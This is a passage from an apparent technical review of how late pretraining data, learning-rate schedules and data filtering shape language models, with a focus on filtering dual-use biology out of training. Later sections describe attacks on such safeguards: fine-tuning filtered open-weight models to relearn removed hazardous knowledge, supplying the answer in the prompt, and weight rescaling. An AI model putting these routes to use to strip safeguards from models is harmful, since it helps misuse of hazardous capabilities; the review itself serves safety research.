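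The released Index-1.9B, however, scores 80.69 on HellaSwag, against 62.63 for the version without instruction data. The far larger Llama 2 13B scores 76.22. Bilibili's team scores these tests in two ways, by the probability of each option's full text and by the probability of its letter, and reports the higher result. The team doesn't explain the jump. The released model may have learned to answer HellaSwag by letter, or it may have trained on similar questions. Either would again be familiarity with the test.

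Familiarity with answer letters can't explain the rise on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, but it may have trained on very similar problems. The rise was even larger when LLM-jp's developers tried OLMo 2's late mixture on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, whose GSM8K score went from 1.17% to 30.17%. This shows that the mixture also works on another team's model. But because the mixture includes GSM8K's own training questions, the result doesn't show how much mathematics the model learned beyond problems of that type. Marin's trial anneals, in which a moderate amount of FLAN helped and encyclopedias did not, are also consistent with scores rising when the training data resembles the test.

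Fine-tuning can distinguish the two effects because it gives every model practice in the format before the test. After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' FLAN mixture made no difference on any of the four tasks. This suggests that late instruction data mostly teaches what fine-tuning would have taught anyway. The gains from code and mathematics remained after fine-tuning, so they probably reflect real learning. The two experiments are hard to compare closely, since Liu and colleagues used smaller models and measured loss instead of correct answers.

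The same problem would affect a test of a final-phase filter. Suppose a developer removes biology from the final mixture, including exam-style exercises, and the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test falls. The model may still know the biology but have had less practice answering such questions. Fine-tuning the filtered and unfiltered models on harmless questions in the same format before testing would reduce this ambiguity.

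### When unfiltered text wins

Researchers who test late mixtures mostly assume that curated text is better. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in May 2026, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto question this assumption for pretraining as a whole. They ask which dataset gives the lowest loss with unlimited compute, when a developer can keep enlarging the model and training it longer until the loss stops falling.

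They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept every document with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", which left 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest was the DCLM-Baseline filter. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the data many times, and measured the models' average loss on three other text collections.

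With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With more compute, it overtook all five filtered versions if the model had at least 330 million weights. A model with 1 billion weights trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss, 3.37. In a model with 15 million weights, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training.

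This is partly because a filtered dataset runs out sooner. DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so a long training run would have to repeat them thousands of times. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tried a filtered version with 100 million tokens, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

Mohri and colleagues also added text designed to be useless. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models. With enough training, a model with 330 million weights did better with most amounts of text whose words had been shuffled than with none. They suggest that shuffled text still carries information about which words belong together. For example, a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris".

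The crossover, where unfiltered text overtakes filtered text, comes later as the dataset grows. For a model with 1 billion weights, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, the second-strictest filter, after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that for a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, the crossover would come at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for the largest training runs. Their two methods of extrapolation agree, but both rely on the same small experiments, and the collection is 24,000 times as large as the largest dataset they tested.

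### Consequences for the two kinds of filter

These results imply that the best threshold for whole-run quality filtering depends on compute, and that developers have reason to discard less text as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce, which they estimate it will be for some time, at least relative to the whole web. Ettinger and colleagues still sort web text by quality for Olmo 3, using a separate curve for each of 24 topics to set how often text of a given quality appears. In one example, they drop the worst 40% of the text and include the best 5% seven times.

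This result leaves the case for curating the end of the run largely unaffected, because Mohri and colleagues used the same data from start to finish in every run. They didn't test whether a model trained on unfiltered text would benefit from a curated final phase. Both sets of experiments are compatible with training on nearly everything for most of the run and then switching to the best text at the end, but neither tests that plan.

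However, their result is not an argument against target filtering. They measured loss on general text, and by that measure any document that teaches the model something is worth keeping. But developers remove dual-use biology because it would teach the model something. If models learn more from more text, they will probably learn the hazardous material too.

The theory that Mohri and colleagues offer for their result makes the difference clearer. They treat a large, well-trained model as if it answered a prompt by looking at similar passages in its training data and counting how they continue, with more weight on the closest matches. Let $p$ be the weighted share of passages that continue with the right answer, $a$ the share of those right passages that a filter keeps, and $b$ the share of the wrong ones that it keeps. The filter then lowers the loss on that prompt by

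$$\Delta = -\log\left(p + (1 - p)\,\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

A filter helps when it keeps a larger share of the right passages than of the wrong ones. In an invented example where $p$ is 0.8 and a quality filter keeps half of the right passages and a tenth of the wrong ones, the loss falls by 0.17. A filter can't lower the loss much more than this when $p$ is already high, as it often seems to be for factual questions. In a small check on four exam subjects, Mohri and colleagues had a language model judge web pages that matched keywords from the questions. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

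A successful target filter instead removes nearly all the close matches, where the right answer is common, and leaves loosely related pages, where it is rare. If it keeps 1% of the right passages and 10% of the wrong ones, the loss rises by 1.03 and the probability of the right answer drops from 0.80 to 0.29. This drop is the intended result of a target filter, though it would be a failure for a quality filter.

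The formula has no term for when the model trained on a passage, so it gives the same result whether text is removed at the end or the same amount is removed at the start. It is an idealised description of filtering throughout the run. The experiment with shuffled words is more worrying for target filtering, because it suggests that large models can learn from very poor material. A few garbled or partial documents that a biology filter misses might still teach a model which terms belong together.

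## How strongly late data shapes the finished model

The timing of a document matters in real training, unlike in Mohri and colleagues' formula, and being seen late has two opposing effects. Little text follows the last documents, so little can overwrite what the model learned from them. But the learning rate is usually low by then, so each of those documents changes the weights only slightly.

### How AdamW weights the updates

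AdamW, the optimiser behind most large language models, does two things at every step. It moves the weights along a rescaled version of the gradient, and it shrinks all of them slightly towards zero, which developers call weight decay. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, $\lambda$ for the strength of the weight decay and $u_t$ for the rescaled gradient, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,u_t$$

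Every later step multiplies an earlier update by another factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$. If we write each update as $-u_i/\lambda$, the finished model contains the update from step $i$ with the coefficient

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j\lambda)$$

These coefficients, together with what remains of the random starting weights, add up to 1. The finished model is therefore a weighted average of all its updates. The share that belongs to the last segment of the run equals whatever the shrinkage during that segment takes away from everything before it:

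$$\text{share} = 1 - \prod_{j \in \text{segment}} (1 - \eta_j\lambda) \approx 1 - \exp\Big(-\sum_{j \in \text{segment}} \eta_j\lambda\Big)$$

The timescale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is roughly the number of steps over which the average runs. Suppose it is 20% of the run at the peak learning rate. If the rate stays at its peak, $\eta\lambda$ sums to 0.5 over the last tenth of the run, so that tenth's share of the average is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or about 39%. If the rate instead falls linearly to zero over the last tenth, the sum halves to 0.25 and the share drops to about 22%. The same arithmetic, ignoring warmup, gives very different shares for schedules that decay throughout.

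| Learning-rate schedule | Share of the ninth tenth | Share of the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24% | 39% |
| Constant, then linear to zero over the last tenth | 31% | 22% |
| Linear to zero over the whole run | 7% | 2.5% |
| Cosine to zero over the whole run | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Under every schedule except the constant one, the ninth tenth of the run has a larger share than the last. The shares also depend on the weight decay. Doubling it halves the timescale to 10% of the run, and the last tenth's share is then 63% with a constant learning rate and 39% with a linear decay over that tenth. With very weak weight decay, the coefficients follow the learning-rate schedule, so the shares reduce to the crude measure, summed learning rate.

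A schedule can work well even when it gives the last updates a small share. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, found that a linear decay of the learning rate to zero over the whole run consistently beat other schedules when the peak rate was well chosen and the amount of data suited the model's size. They explain this with the same weighted average. A high rate early on moves the model away from its random starting point, and a falling rate later spreads the average over more updates, which cancels out more of the noise from single batches. Their model with 610 million weights, trained on 80 tokens per weight with decay to zero, reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per weight with the common decay to a tenth of the peak. That comparison applies to training on the same kind of data throughout, so a developer who saves the best text for the end has more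 to lose from a low final rate.

### Why the weighting doesn't apply directly to facts

The coefficients weight updates, but how much the model learns from each update depends on what it has already learned. When a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1 - p$. The push is about a tenth as strong for a token the model predicts with probability 0.9 as for one it predicts with probability 0.01. By the final phase, a model that has trained on 42 billion tokens of biology predicts much of that biology well, so more of it would change the model less than its share of the updates implies.

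The shrinkage also destroys less than its size suggests. In the example with a decay over the last tenth, the weights from the first nine tenths end up multiplied by 0.78. If the model lost 22% of what it had learned, its predictions would get worse, and the gradients would push the weights back. Many late updates therefore only replace what the weight decay has just removed, so a late update can have a large coefficient without teaching the model anything new.

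### Measuring what the finished model retains

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness have also measured retention directly, in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They take the finished model, go back through its training batches in order, and record its loss on each one. The result is the training re-evaluation curve:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t) = \mathcal{L}(B_t;\, \theta_T)$$

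Here $B_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ is the finished model. An ordinary training curve instead uses the model as it was at step $t$. Because the batches are random draws from one mixture, they are equally difficult on average, and the finished model's curve would be flat if it retained all of them equally. Across about 600 curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights, the team typically found a valley, usually in the later part of training, where the finished model predicts the batches best.

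The AdamW coefficients alone would put this valley too early. With a timescale of 20% and a linear decay over the whole run, they peak at about 55% of the way through. The team therefore adds a second factor, which discounts early updates because the model has since moved to a different part of the loss landscape, where those updates no longer help as much. With $\hat{t}$ for the fraction of training completed, the predicted shape is

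$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{re}}(\hat{t}) = 1 - c(\hat{t})^{0.5} \cdot \hat{t}^{\,m}$$

The exponent $m$ depends on the timescale and the number of tokens per weight. The team fitted that dependence on its smallest models, and the shapes it predicted for models up to 30 times as large had a correlation of about 0.98 with the real curves. A developer can therefore estimate, before training starts, where the valley will be.

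The curve measures how well the finished model remembers particular batches, not how much it knows about a subject. The model does about as well on early batches as on new text from the same mixture. It has lost the extra familiarity with those particular documents but kept what they had in common with the rest, or it would do badly on new text too. A model that knows a great deal about biology but no longer remembers any one biology paper could also produce a flat curve. The valley gets shallower as the number of tokens per weight rises, so long training runs leave less memory of any individual batch.

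### The placement test

The same team tested whether the valley is also the best place for valuable text. It trained models with 610 million weights on 45 billion tokens from a general mixture and 5 billion from a mixture with much more computer code, which it treated as the high-quality data. For each of three learning-rate schedules, it trained ten models, each with the 5 billion tokens in a different tenth of the run. It then measured each model's loss on held-out text of the same kind as the code-heavy mixture.

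In all three cases, the best tenth was the one where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. The clearest result came from a schedule that cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the best data was before the cut, while the rate was still high, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling afterwards. With a linear decay to zero, the re-evaluation curve turned upwards as the rate approached zero, so the team concludes that the ideal position is slightly before the end.

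In a further test, the team took a model with 3.9 billion weights that had finished training on 900 billion tokens and trained it on another 18 billion, including a block of 1.3 billion with extra mathematics. Putting the block halfway through this extra training gave a lower loss on mathematical text than putting it at the end, at each of three learning rates. The differences were small, since the block was 0.14% of all training. At the highest rate, even the halfway position left the model worse than it had been before the extra training.

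The general mixture in the 50-billion-token test contained no code repositories, so each model got nearly all its code in one stretch. This is close to a run that filters the target text out of general pretraining and then adds it in the final phase. In the test, 5 billion tokens could have quite different effects depending on where they came in training. We can't infer from this what happens when a subject is present for the first nine tenths of a run and absent from the last tenth, because every model trained on the same amount of code and none trained on code throughout and then stopped.

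### Learning-rate decay and curated data

Much of the best text's value is lost if the learning rate is already low when the model trains on it. Luo, Sun and colleagues tested this in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025) by sorting the data instead of moving a block of it. They scored 30 billion tokens of web text for quality and trained models with 1.5 billion weights on them, either in random order or from worst to best. All the models trained on the same text, so any difference came from the order and the learning rate schedule.

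At a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text, but most of this advantage disappeared under WSD and cosine schedules. Luo and colleagues then varied the length of the decay (0%, 6%, 18% or 37% of the run) and its final learning rate. The sorted order helped less as the decay got longer and its final rate got lower. The comparison in the *Index SLM Technical Report* fits this pattern, since more curated text helped under WSD but not under cosine.

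They explain the result by splitting each gradient into a signal, which points in a consistently useful direction, and noise, which varies from batch to batch. A lower learning rate reduces the effect of both. With randomly ordered data, this helps near the end of training, when noise is the main obstacle. But when the best text comes last, the schedule also shrinks the updates with the strongest signal.

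The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate less. The best final rate was about a third of the peak for sorted data, compared with close to zero for data in random order. The second remedy, which Luo and colleagues call curriculum model averaging, is to sort the data from worst to best, keep the rate constant, and average the last few checkpoints (six by default). The averaging reduces noise, as lowering the rate would have done.

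On data that had already passed a strict filter, the method scored 50.95 on average across eight benchmarks, against 50.56 for random order with WSD. The gain was larger when they imitated mid-training, with text of ordinary quality in the first phase:

| Order of the data | Learning rate | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random within each phase | Decays to near zero | 47.49 |
| Both phases sorted together | Decays to near zero | 48.01 |
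| Random within each phase | Constant, checkpoints averaged | 47.71 |
| Only the final phase sorted | Constant, checkpoints averaged | 47.45 |
| Each phase sorted separately | Constant, checkpoints averaged | 48.69 |
| Both phases sorted together | Constant, checkpoints averaged | 48.69 |

Combining averaging with a moderate decay raised the gain to about 1.6 points. The differences are small and the models are weak, with MMLU scores around 30, not far above guessing. The table also gives only one score per configuration. The pattern in the loss is more convincing than any single benchmark average.

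Sorting only the final phase gave no gain, even with a constant learning rate and averaging. The benefit appeared only when the ordinary text of the first phase was sorted too. Luo and colleagues suggest that training on the poorest text first gives a model time to forget some of that text's bad effects. If they are right, early exposure to harmful text would also matter less than late exposure. However, they did not measure forgetting of any particular text, and their quality score doesn't identify harmful subjects.

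Averaging doesn't give the last text full weight either. An update made between the fifth and sixth checkpoints is present only in the sixth, which has a weight of one fifth under the default setting. But the learning rate stays high while the model trains on that text, so the updates are larger.

A much longer run points the same way. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, sorting most of the sources in the last 960 billion by quality. They compared three versions of that phase by estimating how much a randomly ordered run with a decaying learning rate would have to cost to match each version's average on 15 benchmarks. Sorted data with a decaying learning rate matched a random run costing 1.65 times as much, and curriculum model averaging matched one costing 2.40 times as much. Both figures come from a fitted curve, which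 the team apparently extended beyond the largest randomly ordered run, so the ranking is more reliable than the multiples. Averaging kept its advantage over random order when the team fine-tuned both models on the same data. A difference in how pretraining ends can therefore survive at least some later training, although here the difference was in mathematics and general ability.

### Concentrating late text or spreading it out

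A developer with a fixed amount of special text can train on it alone at the very end, or start earlier and mix it with ordinary text. Kotha and Liang tried both with 4 million tokens of special text in runs of 4 billion tokens. Under a WSD schedule, mixing ordinary web text back into the last stage helped as much as having 1.53 times as much special text for code, 1.85 times for mathematics and 2.06 times for instructions. Also moving some of the special text into the earlier stage raised the figures for mathematics and instructions to 2.49 and 4.80. For both, putting all the special text at the end without any ordinary text gave the worst loss of all the arrangements they tried.

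*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that this preference depends on the learning rate. The team trained a model with 630 million weights on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate decayed throughout the second period, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave the lower loss on mathematics. When the rate stayed constant, or began to decay when the mathematics began, training on mathematics alone at the end worked best.

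The team then varied how long to wait before lowering the learning rate. In all 19 comparisons, which covered two kinds of model and included a test with code, it worked best to keep the rate at its peak after the special text arrived and lower it only over the last 10% to 40% of training on that text. The model then makes large updates on the text first, followed by a short period of noise reduction.

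Final phases that follow this advice would give late data more influence than most published recipes do. A late filter is also most likely to make a difference in these phases, because the model trains on the replacement text at a high learning rate. In a phase as short as Llama 3's, adding or removing a subject could not change the model much.

### How slowly facts fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how quickly a model forgets a fact after it stops appearing in the training text. They wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the continued training of OLMo models, the predecessors of OLMo 2. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either verbatim or paraphrased. After each appearance, the probability that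 the model gave the right answer to a fill-in question jumped, then fell.

The loss was fast at first and then ever slower. If $R$ is the share of the gain that remains and $t$ the number of steps since its peak, then

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

so going from 100 to 200 steps costs as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The rate $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26 for the model with 7 billion weights. Repeated identical text mostly faded faster than paraphrases, and a lower learning rate slowed the fading. For text from the first half of a run, the last tenth lengthens the gap by at most a quarter, which at the fastest of these rates would cost less than 6% of the original gain. This extends the curve far beyond the roughly 2,000 steps that Chang and colleagues followed, so it is only a rough guide.

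Chang and colleagues also found that a single exposure raised the probability by about the same amount whether the model had already trained on 170 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. A late document's advantage therefore comes from being recent and from the training schedule, not from the model being more advanced.

They propose that a model learns a fact only if it sees the fact again before the gain from the last exposure fades, so that the gains build up. If so, a late filter would affect rare details most, since the model holds them weakly, and widely repeated facts least. But they measured probabilities, not answers the model writes, and ten mentions of an invented government are very different from thousands of documents on a real subject. A hazardous subject that appears in many wordings throughout pretraining should fade more slowly than their passages did.

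### Adding text and leaving it out

Nearly all these experiments add or reorder text, and they show that late text can change a model strongly when the learning rate is high enough. But a late filter produces no gradient against what the model has already learned. The model loses knowledge of the filtered subject only if training on other text overwrites it or weight decay, which shrinks all weights by the same factor, erodes it.

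Two results show that such losses occur when most of the text in each batch changes. When Luo and colleagues reversed their sorting and trained from best to worst at a constant learning rate, the loss on high-quality text rose gradually during training. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, models that ended on pure mathematics predicted web text less well than those that kept some web text in the mixture. In both cases, the models may have adjusted to a different style and vocabulary without losing many facts. A target filter removes less than a tenth of the documents and replaces them with more of the same mixture, so it should shift the model much less.

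The AdamW weighting gives a rough estimate of $R$, the share of the whole-run effect that final-phase filtering achieves. If the target text is spread evenly through the run and knowledge is proportional to the weighted share of updates, filtering the last tenth of the run in the worked example would give an $R$ of about 0.39 with a constant learning rate, 0.22 if the rate decays over that tenth, and 0.025 if it decays linearly throughout the run. The true value is probably lower, partly because training on related text, such as ordinary biology, keeps rebuilding weights that the target knowledge also depends on. It could be higher for rare details that need constant repetition.

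## Experiments on removing knowledge by filtering

Researchers can test estimates like these by deliberately removing a subject from the training text and measuring what the model then knows about it. O'Brien and colleagues published such an experiment, which included a separate final training phase, in August 2025. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Refusals added in post-training give little protection in such models, so the researchers wanted models that had never learned the hazardous material.

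### A strict and a lenient filter

The strict filter uses only the blocklist of technical terms. The team used a language model to propose terms from 15,231 research papers on dual-use biology, and kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. But only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the subject, so it also removed a lot of harmless text.

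The lenient filter adds a second step, in which a small classifier checks each flagged document and clears the harmless ones. The team trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents and set a cautious threshold, so that a document stayed out if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% probability of being on the subject. This filter removed 4.96% of documents in the final mixture, about half as many as the blocklist alone. Applying it to both phases took 0.83% of the training compute.

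Late text had a fair chance to influence these models. At the start of the final phase, the team raised the learning rate again, apparently to its original peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve over 11,921 steps. With the team's weight decay of 0.1, this phase gets about 16% of the AdamW weighting, although it used only 9% of the tokens.

### Two tests of proxy knowledge

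O'Brien and colleagues tested proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts that often accompany dangerous ones. They began with WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore made two versions that are harder to answer with such shortcuts.

For the multiple-choice version, the team dropped the 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The cloze version has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the options together. Instead, the test program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and takes the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

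To test whether the filtered model scored lower only because it had less practice with the multiple-choice format, the team also fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice exercises screened with the blocklist. The unfiltered model's score rose by 2.07 points and the filtered model's by 1.96, so the gap stayed at nearly 10 points, which suggests that the filtered model does know less biology.

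### The grid of filters

The appendix gives results for the unfiltered model and for every combination of the two filters. The last column shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge and language understanding.

| Filter in general pretraining | Filter in the final phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
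| Strict | Lenient | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Filtering lowered the multiple-choice score by 6 to 9 points and the cloze score by 10 to 12 points, which brought the cloze score to about the level of guessing. It hardly reduced the model's general ability.

The differences among the four filtered models are much smaller, at most 2.8 points on the multiple-choice test and 2.3 on the cloze test. With this many questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points for a multiple-choice score near 35% and about 1.3 points for a cloze score near 25%. The team also trained only one model per combination, so some of the variation may come from randomness in training.

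The grid doesn't reliably show how much the final phase matters. On average across the two pretraining filters, the stricter final filter raised the multiple-choice score by 1.4 points but lowered the cloze score by the same amount, which is consistent with noise.

Even a clear difference would not have measured the effect of filtering only the final phase, because all four filtered models had the subject filtered out of both phases. They differ only in how strict the filter was in each phase. Even the model with a lenient filter followed by a strict one is not a case of late filtering, since the lenient filter had already removed much of the hazardous text from general pretraining. Of the four possible runs, O'Brien and colleagues covered only the one with no filtering and the one with both phases filtered. They did not train a model with only the final phase filtered or one with only general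 pretraining filtered, so we can't calculate $R$. They did release checkpoints from just before the final phase, so adding the two missing runs would take much less compute.

The team also tried to reduce the strictly filtered model's knowledge further by adding false text to the final phase. A language model rewrote the papers on dual-use biology to make them wrong, in one version with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and in another with constant references to school-level cell biology. Adding these papers made the model slightly slower to relearn the subject on the multiple-choice test, but its scores on the other tests rose more often than they fell.

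The team suspects that the false papers made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess better. That would fit Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models can learn something even from shuffled text. A developer who replaces hazardous text with similar text in the final phase could therefore partly defeat the filter.

### Unwanted topics in curated mixtures

A curated mixture can concentrate an unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with an even more lenient filter, which removed a document only if the classifier gave some part of it a probability above one half. This filter removed 0.94% of the documents in general pretraining but 2.02% of those in the final mixture.

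The blocklist found a much smaller difference, 8.42% against 9.36%. Many of the documents it flags only happen to contain two technical terms, and these false alarms may be about equally common in both mixtures, which would hide the difference. If the classifier's figures are closer to the truth, and we again treat document shares as token shares, the final phase would contain about 18% of all flagged tokens rather than the 10% expected from its length.

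But the classifier may make the difference look larger than it is. Its training examples were mostly scientific papers, so it may detect hazardous biology more easily in a paper than in a forum post, and papers are far more common in the final mixture. The team tried to reduce this bias by having a language model rewrite the example papers as articles, lectures and exams, and by adding labelled web pages.

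The mixture is also unusually rich in science. The team chose it partly to raise the WMDP-Bio score, because they wanted an unfiltered model that knew enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference. Academic papers made up 23% of the tokens, compared with 6% in the 50-billion-token mixture for OLMo 2. A final phase devoted to mathematics and code might well contain less biology than the general web. Developers therefore have to run the target filter on the final mixture to find out whether quality filtering has made a subject rarer or more common.

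### Starting the filter later

An experiment on medical text comes much closer to one of the missing runs. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to make them bad at medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject.

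The main idea was to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. A small classifier labels every token as medical or not. In the simpler version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them, because the training program ignores the loss on them. The other version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

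Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in the documents that a document-level classifier flagged as medical, only half the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore misses many short medical passages and removes much non-medical text. When token and document filtering reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford measure the effect of a filter as a slowdown in compute. They take the filtered model's loss on medical text and ask how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss:

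$$S = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered, same medical loss}}}$$

For the largest model, token removal caused a more than 7,000-fold compute slowdown, meaning the model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

An appendix then varies when filtering starts, in models with up to 521 million weights. Each model trained normally on medical text until a certain point, then with loss masking for the rest of the run. Starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. Rathi and Radford describe filtering only towards the end as "exponentially worse" than filtering throughout.

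This sounds worse for late filtering than it is, because the slowdown is a ratio of compute. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute, so each tenfold change in compute changes the logarithm of the loss by about the same amount. If the slowdown shrinks exponentially as the start moves later, and reaches 1 when the filter never starts, we get

$$S(x) = S_0^{\,1-x}, \qquad R = \frac{\ln S(x)}{\ln S_0} = 1 - x$$

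Here $x$ is the fraction of the run before the filter starts, and $S_0$ is the slowdown from filtering throughout. A filter that covers only the last tenth of the run would then have about a tenth of the whole-run effect, measured on the logarithm of the loss. The reported tenfold drop at 40% would fit this curve if $S_0$ were about 320. The real curve may well bend, so an $R$ of 0.1 is only a rough estimate, but it is consistent with the share of the target text that such a filter removes.

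Late filtering probably looked weaker here than it would in a run that kept the learning rate high. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of its peak, so the last tenth of the steps contributed only about 2% of the summed learning rate. The data also came from the same web pages throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the rest of the mixture changes at the same time.

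In their conclusion, Rathi and Radford write that most of the gains from filtering are "won early". They infer that a developer could keep a filtered model for the public and use little compute to train the missing subject back into a copy for trusted users. But the filters in the appendix differed only in when they started, and all of them continued to the end of the run. The experiment therefore supports starting early, but doesn't show that a developer could stop filtering early and keep the benefit. Models relearn a subject quickly, which suggests that the benefit would be lost.

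### How quickly filtered models relearn a subject

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the papers about dual-use biology for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated all the weights, and two trained only small added matrices. For comparison, they did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal response to text on a chosen subject.

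The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no biology in them quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Presumably the circuit-broken models had only lost access to the knowledge, while the filtered models had never learned it.

Like the circuit-broken models, a model filtered only at the end would have trained on the subject for hundreds of billions of tokens. Even if its biology score fell, some of the knowledge might remain and return after a little further training. A test of final-phase filtering therefore has to measure relearning as well as scores at the end of pretraining.

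Even filtering the whole pretraining run isn't a strong barrier in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that a single fine-tuning run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested that good data may be harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests, which contain only proxy knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

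Filtering also gives no protection when the information is in the prompt. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the researchers supplied a passage with the answer, whereas models with circuit breaking did poorly even with the passage. Using both methods protected best against most attacks, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

The protein models relearned even more easily. The team filtered viral proteins out of the data throughout pretraining for models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, which hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens at every size, compared with about 315 billion tokens of pretraining. The largest model needed the most compute, but retraining it still cost less than 80 dollars. Suitable protein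 sequences are mostly public, so getting the data isn't much of an obstacle either.

These results suggest that it is risky to filter general pretraining data and then leave the final phase unfiltered. In the worked example, the unfiltered final phase contains 4.7 billion flagged tokens, about 15 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning. These tokens would be mixed with much more other text, and many would be false alarms, but the model could still relearn a good part of the subject.

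### A dispute about why relearning is slow

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) doubt that missing knowledge explains the slow relearning. Different weights can compute the same function, and the choice of weights affects how much each training step changes the model. The team rescaled some weights in O'Brien and colleagues' released models without changing any outputs, then fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio questions.

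After rescaling, the filtered model fitted the training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this factor is taken into account.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They ran only 293 updates, about 3% of the number in the original attack, with three random seeds. On questions the models had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54% versus 60%), though the results varied a lot between seeds.

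Their argument also doesn't affect the scores in the grid, because rescaling doesn't change a model's answers. The filtered models do have less knowledge at release. How much longer they take to catch up is less certain. Comparisons between whole-run and final-phase filtering would have the same problem if they used only one fine-tuning method.

### Suppression is different from omission

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text from the start and varied when they began active suppression, which trains the model to predict medical text badly. Starting suppression later made medical knowledge harder to relearn. The experiment did not test when to start filtering, although its result seems to contradict the finding that early filtering works best.

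They first removed the most medical documents from a collection of educational web pages, up to 20% of the tokens. During training, they then took some of the removed documents and moved the weights in the direction that raises the loss on them, which researchers call gradient ascent. Leaving aside the optimiser's rescaling, each such step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta_t\,\nabla \ell_F(\theta)$$

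where $\ell_F$ is the loss on the medical documents, $\eta_t$ the current learning rate and $c$ the strength of the suppression. In the standard setting, the team took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps. At 1 billion weights, the resulting model needed about 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model that was only filtered to reach the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

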